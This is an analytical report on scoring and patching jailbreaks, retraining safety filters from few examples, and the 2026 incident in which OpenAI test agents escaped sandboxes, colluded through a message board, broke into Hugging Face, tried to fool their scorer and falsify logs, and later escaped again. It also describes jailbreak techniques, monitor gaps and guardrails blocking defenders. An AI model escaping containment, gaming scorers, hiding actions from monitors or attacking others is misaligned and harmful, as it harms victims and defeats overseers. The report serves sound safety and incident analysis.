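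Anthropic allows assessors to raise a level when jailbreaks combine. It is less clear how this works with the rule that ends scoring at zero when a jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, since two such jailbreaks could still be dangerous together. The simplest solution is to score the combination from the beginning as a new jailbreak, which requires keeping CJS-0 reports on file.

Checking every combination by hand is impractical, because 50 open reports make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. SC Media's article suggests recording what access an attacker needs before using each software flaw and what access the attacker has after. The same idea would work for jailbreaks. If one technique gets the model to identify a flaw and another works only when the attacker can already describe one, a program can match the two and send the pair to a person.

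A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to choose low scores. The rule against lowering a level helps only after someone has scored the axes, and those scores are judgements too. An assessor who scores the capability gain as 0 instead of 1 ends the process immediately, whatever the other scores would have been.

Anthropic could argue that capability gain is the easiest axis for outsiders to check. Anyone with the prompts from Amazon's report can give other models the same tasks and compare the results. A developer that falsely rates the gain as zero therefore risks being caught, but only if somebody independent gets the prompts. CAISI, a government laboratory, could run this comparison without making the technique public, and could choose harder test cases than those in Amazon's report. The Forum's rating would be less independent, because its members all have products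 that somebody may jailbreak next.

### What each level leads to

Since July, security researchers have been able to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic for review through a programme on HackerOne. A private report can lower a jailbreak's rating, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores 0 for discoverability. If the reporter publishes the technique, that score can suddenly rise to the maximum. This is reasonable when the rating is used to decide how urgently to act, but the developer has to be ready for the change.

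Anthropic has said it wants to use the scale to decide how to respond, but it has promised very little for any particular level.

| Action | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Start preliminary countermeasures | Immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class |
| Tell the government | Quickly, for "significant" jailbreaks, with no level specified |
| Watch the main channels for jailbreak reports | Around the clock, whatever the severity |
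| Retrain a classifier or widen the safety margin | No level or deadline |
| Suspend accounts, or withdraw or restore a model | No level or deadline |

Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A developer should act immediately in that situation. It is harder to decide what to do about a jailbreak that could lead to such an attack but hasn't yet. The scale gives that jailbreak a number but doesn't specify how to respond, or at what level a government should order a stop.

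Even Anthropic's promise of immediate action applies only after it has confirmed the jailbreak's severity, and it has set no deadline for confirmation. If confirmation takes three days and the first countermeasure takes an hour, attackers can use the jailbreak for 73 hours. Anthropic could shorten that time by temporarily lowering the classifier's threshold as soon as a credible report arrives, then adjusting it when the rating is ready.

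## Retraining a filter from a few observed attacks: the Rapid Response experiments

A lower threshold is only a stopgap until the developer retrains the classifier, often with just one or two examples of the new jailbreak. Attackers can reword these examples in minutes. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether so few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

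People had publicly broken several fixed defences within hours of release, including the representation rerouting that Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed assuming that some jailbreaks will work, watching for them, and blocking each one before many people can use it.

### A benchmark for defences that change

The benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six known jailbreaking techniques, each in two versions. The defender sees examples of only one version, and the other simulates an attacker changing the technique after the developer has blocked it.

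| Technique | How it works | Version the defender sees | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewording the request | Ordinary rewording | Adds translated words, typing errors and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task | Completing a table or a program | Completing a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | That instruction alone | Also tells the model how to begin its answer |
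| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Fewer examples | More examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Plain text | Encoded text |
| Cipher | Writes the request in code | Caesar cipher or number codes | Morse code |

Each set of attacks covers 100 harmful requests, and no request appears in more than one set, so a filter can't score well just by memorising earlier requests. The researchers tested GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta that labels user requests as safe or unsafe. They assumed that the operator could recognise a harmful answer afterwards, for example through a human reviewer, but not in time to stop it.

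### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

A single jailbreak is poor training material because the filter may learn only its exact wording. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model write variants, a step they called jailbreak proliferation. They gave the model a successful jailbreak and a new harmful goal. The model first summarised the strategy behind the jailbreak, then wrote a prompt that applied it to the new goal. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each technique.

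Some variants went wrong. In one case the goal was a home-made bomb, but the generated prompt kept the jailbreak's framing and asked for a device that could warn the neighbourhood in an emergency. Using this variant as training data trains the filter to block a harmless question.

The researchers compared five ways of using the variants:

| Method | What it does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
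| Regex | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts | Very well on familiar attacks, much worse on changed ones |
| Embedding | Represents each request as numbers and trains a simple statistical classifier on them | Lost much of its effect on changed attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks with each request | Carried over to changed attacks better than regex or embedding |
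| Defense prompt | Adds text to the request that reminds the model of its principles | Sometimes better on changed attacks, but gained little from extra variants |
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter | Best on both versions, with the smallest rise in refusals |

Guard fine-tuning trains the filter on the observed jailbreaks and their variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of requests to ChatGPT. The training set has about 12,000 prompts for the two open models and about 10,000 for GPT-4o, because many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o. The filter trains on each prompt once, in batches of 32, so 12,000 prompts produce about 375 small updates to a set of added weights.

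Training also shifts the filter's scores, so the old threshold may now block more or fewer requests than before. The researchers reset it so that

refusal rate after training = refusal rate before training

on the training data. Without this step, a filter could appear to improve simply by blocking more of everything.

### What one example was worth

Given one example of each attack technique, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) and that of changed versions by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15).

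After the update, the average success rate across the familiar and changed versions of the attacks was about 1.3%. If both versions had worked equally often before the update, their success rate would have fallen from roughly 38% to roughly 0.2% for familiar attacks and 2.4% for changed ones.

Retraining helped even without variants, but much less. When the researchers trained the filter only on copies of the observed jailbreaks, 12% of attacks still worked, about nine times as many as with the variants. Variants helped the regex and embedding defenses less, roughly halving the attack success rate. For guard fine-tuning, using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though not every step up in ability helped. More real examples also generally helped, in tests with up to 25 per technique.

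All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts, an increase that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. The test was easy because moderation tools had already removed inappropriate content from those prompts, so few would have been borderline. The filter had also trained on other WildChat prompts, which probably helped it recognise that kind of traffic. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the methods would refuse a virologist or a security engineer, whose ordinary questions resemble attacks.

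The experiments also did not test the updated filter against anyone actively trying to get past it. The changed versions of the attacks were a fixed set, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the update worked might design an attack around it.

Rapid response also allows the first attack to succeed. That is tolerable if an attacker needs the model's help many times, because the developer can block the jailbreak partway through. It is a poor defence if a single answer, such as a working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software, is enough to do the damage.

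### Rapid response in real products

Anthropic adopted the method for the launch of Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) argues that building a biological or chemical weapon usually takes a long time and repeated help, so rapid response suits this kind of threat. The company gets examples of attacks from a bug bounty, monitors that check conversations after the fact, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It aims to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks", depending on severity. The classifier it trained after Amazon's report in June 2026 took about two weeks.

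OpenAI looks for attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its automated attacker for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read and send the user's email. The attacker tries an injection on a simulated agent, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before using it. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against a new class of such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much the update helped.

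The most detailed evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the company's commercial filter since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples of it. Language models then generate and check about 4,000 training prompts, and the system retrains the filter. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did the work.

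In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the generating models also handled badly. Results for two of the threats show why a count of missed attacks isn't enough:

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
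| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

The old filter already caught nearly all the harmful role-play, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play. Training on more harmful examples would have made it block even more harmless prompts. Ming and colleagues therefore run the current filter on every generated prompt eight times and keep all the prompts for which its classification is wrong or uncertain. They add a sample of the easy prompts, with a larger share from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the filter already handles well, so that training doesn't overcorrect.

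These figures come from Sangfor's own tests. The system handles only single requests or one exchange at a time, so it cannot catch a Crescendo attack that builds up over ten messages.

### Filters that learn during an attack

Even 16 hours is a long time to leave a working jailbreak unblocked. Some researchers have tried to remove the wait by letting the filter update itself during use.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that detects prompts unlike its training data and updates on each one it finds. In tests with ten jailbreaking techniques, the filter typically reached its best performance after two updates, each using a single prompt. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. Retraining all the filter's weights, instead of a small added set, lowered that score to 80%.

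Those results don't show how often the filters would label harmless prompts unsafe, because the tests for each technique contained only attacks. One technique translates harmful requests into Zulu, and a filter that labelled everything in Zulu unsafe would have scored 100% on it. Yang's team also trained only on attacks that the detector had correctly identified, but the detector's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as new attacks. At that rate, a live service handling a million requests would add about 35,000 ordinary prompts to its training data.

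A detector that looks for unusual prompts can also miss harmful prompts written in ordinary language. When Ming and colleagues tested this method on two kinds of misinformation, none of the prompts looked unusual, so the filter never updated.

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, tested a defence against automated attackers that revise a prompt after each failure. A small model rewrites every incoming prompt to make any hidden intent plainer, and the main model answers the rewritten version. Whenever the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as an attack and trains the rewriting model further on it.

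An attacker who sends the same prompt with small changes would push every update in one direction. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each update into two parts and shrink the repetitive one:

update = 0.01 × part that repeats the direction of recent updates + new part

On Llama 3 70B, five kinds of attack succeeded 91–99% of the time without a defence. They succeeded 45–62% of the time against a rewriting model that didn't update, and 30–36% of the time when the model was updated during the attack. Leaving out the damping step raised the attacks' success rate by about 11 percentage points.

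Because the system uses the main model's refusals as its training signal, it trains on a wrongly refused harmless question as though it were an attack. It also doesn't learn from successful jailbreaks, the attacks that matter most, because they produce no refusal.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) closes part of that gap with two checks. When the output check catches a jailbreak that the input check missed, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for the input check's collection of known attacks. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) also stores detected jailbreaks and trains its detector while in use, much as SHIELD does for requests that waste computing power. None of these systems can learn from an attack that every check misses.

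Attackers can also build on a jailbreak that only partly works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system that government testers used to refine a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Replaying the original attack against an updated filter would therefore prove little. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests with fixed attacks, then tests with attacks that adapt to each defence, and then another adaptive test after retraining.

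### From one confirmed jailbreak to a safe update

Suppose a bounty hunter reports that a chatbot answers forbidden chemistry questions when they appear as dialogue in a play. The team runs the reported prompt 50 times through the live service and gets a harmful answer 15 times, which confirms the report and gives a baseline success rate of 30%. The team can then remove parts of the prompt one at a time. If the attack works without the stage directions but fails without the second character, the variants need a second character.

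Next, the team generates variants with other harmful questions, along with harmless plays, because without these the filter could learn to flag plays in general. For a new jailbreaking technique, Ming and colleagues make about half the training prompts harmless, and 20–30% of those are deliberately borderline. The team should also run the harmful variants on an unfiltered copy of the model and discard those that no longer produce harmful answers, like the bomb request that turned into a warning device.

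The team has to keep some variants out of training and use them for testing. Holding back whole groups, such as radio scripts, plays in other languages and attacks that people wrote by hand, is better than splitting the variants at random. Because 1,000 variants of one prompt include many near-copies, a random split would put some in both the training and test sets, and a filter that had only memorised the example would pass. Sangfor tests mainly on real traffic, where it is harder for a filter to pass by recognising patterns typical of the model that generated the training data.

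For the retraining, Ming and colleagues start from the original base model each time and use the data they have kept from every round so far. This takes longer than adjusting the current filter, but a bad update leaves nothing behind when they discard it. They then apply a release rule based on F1 scores out of 100:

- below 90 on the new threat, generate new data;
- at least 95 on the new threat, with no earlier threat down by more than five points, release the filter;
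- otherwise, train further on the remaining mistakes and test again.

After two failed attempts, a person takes over.

The check on harmless traffic needs a large sample. If the old filter blocks 0.10% of harmless requests and the new one blocks 0.15%, then in a test of 10,000 requests they would block about 10 and 15, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million requests, they would block about 1,000 and 1,500. The team can get a sample that size by replaying stored traffic, which doesn't affect users, if its privacy rules allow it. It also needs a separate test on requests from groups such as playwrights and chemistry teachers, because a large increase in blocks for a small group barely changes the overall rate.

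The new filter can first run beside the old one, only recording what it would have blocked. The team can then switch it on for 1% of accounts, then 10%, and so on. The split is by account because, if each request went to the old or new filter at random, an attacker could resend a blocked prompt until it reached the old one. A gradual release leaves most accounts exposed for longer, so during a serious attack the team might keep a lower threshold on the old filter until the new one has replaced it.

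Finally, the team keeps the held-back attacks as a regression test and never trains on them. The test also needs new prompts, because attackers will find new wordings. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) offers one way to supply them. When a new attack technique appears, the method applies it to a set of models, adds the resulting prompts to a pool, and selects a new test from that pool.

### Bad data and new mistakes

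Retraining a filter on observed attacks gives attackers a way to influence what it learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can get corrupted samples into Rapid Response's training data, and that the retrained classifier may then block chosen kinds of harmless requests or miss jailbreaks it should catch.

Reproducing each report removes false ones, which is partly why Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation. But a person who confirms 30 examples hasn't checked the 4,000 prompts that a language model generates from them. Someone who read a random 100 of those prompts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad prompt if 3% were bad, but only a 63% chance if 1% were, and might not recognise it as bad. Tests from outside the pipeline are a useful second check, since an attacker who has corrupted the training data would have to corrupt the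 tests separately.

Training on genuine data can also weaken a filter. In Sangfor's fifth update, an extra round of training raised the filter's scores by one to five points on all five threats it had learned so far, but lowered its score on mathematical obfuscation, an attack type it had not yet learned, from 73.2 to 68.7. In live use, the release test could not have included that attack before someone discovered it.

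The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so a filter that lost four points on an old threat in each of five updates would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. Sangfor's filter didn't decline like that over its six updates, but comparing each new version with the best earlier score would guard against it.

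## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the reviews that followed

The attackers in most of the cases so far were people, but in July 2026 they were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Over a weekend, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test. Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own a week later. Both companies then published reviews, and OpenAI let outside researchers investigate part of the incident.

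### How Hugging Face detected and contained the attack

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signs of an attack from routine activity in its security data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals.

The agents got in by uploading datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to run commands. OpenAI later reported that the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The break-in began on Saturday 11 July, so at that speed they could do most of their damage before anyone came to work on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

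To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, removed the access they had set up for themselves and rebuilt the affected machines. It also cancelled the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) the agents had stolen, and began replacing others as a precaution. Cleaning the servers alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agents had already shared some of the stolen keys with one another.

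The first disclosure mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to OpenAI's later account, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of source code, and took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face identified five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed.

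Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets. Tampering could have harmed developers, who download these files and run them on their own machines. One agent submitted a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live product.

### Guardrails that blocked the investigators

The investigators used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions and determine which credentials the agents had touched and which actions had done real harm. They first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

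This is the dual-use problem from the Fable 5 case, and a fallback doesn't necessarily help, because the weaker model may refuse too. The false positives also came at an especially bad time, because there might have been a stolen key the investigators didn't know about while they looked for a usable model.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. The investigators used it to do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

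Vetting should include a rehearsal. A team could give the model the log of an old incident and check whether it finds what the human investigators found. The team should also plant a few false instructions in the log, because an attacker who expects a language model to read it can leave a prompt injection there. For the same reason, the model should only be able to read evidence and not, for example, delete files or cancel accounts. A small company may not own the hardware to run a large model, but it can arrange in advance to rent some.

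OpenAI responded by expanding access for vetted defenders. By 28 July it had added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets approved security teams use more of its models' cyber capabilities, and it later offered defenders tiered access under the name Daybreak. But Hugging Face joined only after the attack, and a company that applies during an attack has to wait for approval. An approved company's logs would also still go to an outside provider, so approved access complements a model on the company's own machines but doesn't replace it.

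### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can write working exploits for software flaws. A successful exploit reveals secret text, called a flag, that the agent submits as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block this kind of work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Two models took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use, and an internal research model trained to be very persistent.

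Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agent could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and connected to the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

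Two staff members of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the attack's height, over 90% joined in quickly. A few refused, and some objected to particular tactics.

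Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, not to steal the test's answers, as the two companies had first said. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got each flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

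The difference affects what OpenAI should change. If the agents only wanted the answers, hiding the answers better might prevent another attack. If they wanted a general way to fool the scorer, OpenAI also has to deal with the tasks that pushed them towards cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

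(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task looks broken. This training could remove a motive that a stronger sandbox would leave in place.

### The warnings from May to July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The report records four occasions when staff or security systems detected something wrong.

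| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that made the leaders of the July response aware of the board or its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
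| 5 July | The software store had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the store offline, cancelled credentials, rebuilt it, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in the store's internal accounts | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

The decision of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, is the hardest to defend because responders already knew that the agents were exchanging messages through the software store and using it to reach other parts of the network. The alert may have seemed less alarming than it would have elsewhere because a hacking test normally produces traffic that looks like hacking. A better trip condition for such a test would depend on where the activity happens. It would allow an agent to attack its assigned target but would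 trip if the agent scanned the company's own network, whatever its reason.

OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July but fixed only part of the problem. Rebuilding the store closed the flaw that responders had found and incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI then restarted testing, and by just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again through another flaw. The same day, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI began ExploitGym experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents.

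A half-open circuit breaker would have let a few agents through first. That might not have been enough, because it took many agents working together to get as far as they did. A more useful trial would have been to run a few hundred agents, including some with unsolved tasks, and watch the rebuilt store for messages.

The model itself also remained a risk, because rebuilding a server couldn't undo what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the persistent research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet, and later found that training had rewarded some of the cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, had failed as much as security.

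The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own password store and gained full control of one of its machines. The time to detect was therefore only part of the delay in the exposure formula from the first section.

At that point OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again to have them cancelled. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials while responding to the attack.

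### The monitor that was not running

By July, OpenAI had a monitor that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The monitor covered many large training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitor didn't cover the tests involved in the attack. OpenAI had also run those tests without the instructions and automatic reviews that limit what its agents do for customers.

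OpenAI knew that long-running models needed closer watching, because it had already paused one such internal model and restored it with a monitor that looked at sequences of actions. In its first account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its safeguards for long-running models out of ExploitGym because it was testing cyber skills. That is a good reason to switch off a classifier that blocks exploits, which would spoil the measurement, but a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor, which can watch for agents leaving the sandbox without interfering with their work inside it.

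OpenAI now says that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents hid very little in their reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI's timeline is also consistent with an alert that early. Agents first got secrets out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If OpenAI counts that as the breach, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, which was about five hours before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials that made the attack possible. The monitor would have had to be triggered by the message board or the escape from the sandbox, which had both begun on 8 July.

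But OpenAI made this claim after its researchers had improved the monitor during the investigation, focusing on the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. Testing the improved monitor on the same attack is like testing a retrained filter on the jailbreaks used to retrain it. The result shows that the monitor now recognises this attack, but it is little evidence of how the monitor would have done in July or how it will do on a different attack.

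The claim also leaves out false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly alerts staff about one in 200 of them. Reviewing those 100 false alarms at half an hour each would take 50 hours. A real alarm among them might wait a long time, and staff who have just dismissed 60 false ones may dismiss it too. OpenAI published no false positive rate with its claim, so outsiders can't tell whether the alert would have stood out.

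An alert doesn't stop anything by itself either. OpenAI got one on 27 June, investigated it correctly and let the run continue. The monitor could have prevented the attack only if the people who received its alert had decided differently.

OpenAI made similar estimates for its other missing safeguards. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have taken part. Seven might have been too few for such a large joint effort, but a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

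A convincing test would use the monitor as it was before the attack, with its threshold fixed in advance. Somebody outside OpenAI would mix records of the attack with a much larger number of ordinary runs, then measure how quickly the monitor flagged the attack records and how many ordinary runs it also flagged. The test should include kinds of escape that OpenAI's researchers hadn't studied.

### What the outside investigators could check

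Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the work. The investigators praised the access, which helped them reach a finding about the agents' motives that corrected the first public explanation of the attack.

The limits of the investigation mattered most for the questions a post-incident review has to answer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the alert of 19 July and most of the warnings in May and June. The investigation also didn't cover how the company handled the incident or the repairs it planned. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they couldn't check its statements about the improved monitor.

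OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. As a safeguard, the investigators negotiated a statement at the top about whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. It says OpenAI removed nothing important, except where the text notes it. Readers can therefore have some confidence in the account of what the agents did, but they have to rely almost entirely on OpenAI for what its staff did.

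The investigators found that agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions to hide their cheating from the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, they succeeded in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records, but a monitor that reads only a list of actions is at risk if an agent can edit that list.

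The chain of thought was more reliable in this case, because the agents made little effort to disguise it. That could change if OpenAI trains models to avoid setting off the monitor, because a model might learn to write harmless reasoning while behaving just as badly. It is therefore safer to compare the reasoning with network records that the agent can't alter.

METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's wider monitoring system that summer, as it stood on 21 July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated it could cover only 75% to 94% of the traffic from the company's more capable internal agents, and that they found ways around it, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full findings, while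 the public received only a broad summary. The researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

### From an alarm to a stop

In its first response, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported every job that used the persistent model's family as shut down. Six days later, staff found another copy still running with little traffic. A company can't stop a model completely unless it knows everywhere the model is running, and one forgotten copy could be enough to continue an attack.

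As a longer-term change, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its most capable models, it also requires this monitoring for every other internal use of tools. OpenAI is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

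The most important of these changes reverses the burden of proof. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Responders confirmed that day that the activity was real, so the new rule would probably have led them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

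An agent can still do a lot in half an hour. Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions in just under 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 80 more actions in the 30 minutes allowed for a decision, and about 900 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed on 19 July. Their busiest hours would have been well above the average. OpenAI therefore planned to stop tests automatically if staff didn't answer an alert, and eventually to have severe problems trigger a shutdown without waiting for staff.

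In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every job gets an identification number, and each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's number to Control Room, which then rejects all further requests from that job.

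OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because all jobs depend on that software. Researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so a stop built into each job could easily be missing or broken. An agent could also tamper with a stop inside its own job more easily than with one on a different system.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again for every request. At the average rate of the July attack, that is enough time for one or two more actions. The 35 seconds start when a monitor or a person triggers the stop, so they don't include the time spent noticing the problem.

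Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already done. In July the agents left Hugging Face's servers running a program that kept checking for new commands. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. After an automatic stop, somebody still has to cancel credentials, remove programs and warn other companies, as Anthropic had to notify the victims after it banned GTG-1002.

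If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request until Control Room is running again. This prevents an agent from escaping the breaker by crashing it, but a fault in Control Room or an attack on it can also halt all of OpenAI's research. That risk is reasonable inside a laboratory, where a stop delays experiments, but it would be much harder to accept for a service that hospitals or businesses rely on. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI applied this rule to its frontier research first. It also checks continuously for models running outside the system, like the copy it missed in July.

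### The September escape and the second pause

After the attack, OpenAI paused its tests and also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it meant to release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its review on 26 August.

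Another agent escaped less than four weeks later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September and reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. A research model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models.

At the same time, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported other incidents, in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case they used developer keys they had found to get data from the Department of Education, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Neither case appeared to expose non-public information. These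 incidents happened before the September escape, so they are evidence of how much OpenAI had missed that summer, not of a new failure.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders had no way to measure whether it had met this condition, as with Microsoft's condition for bringing back Tay. But before restarting, OpenAI cut training off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training on 1 October.

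This was a much better recovery test than the restart of 7 July, because agents attacked the repaired system. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's conclusion that none of the escape routes it found was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to use or visible to the monitors may remain, so the safety of the new environment still depends partly on the monitors detecting an escape and on somebody stopping it in time.

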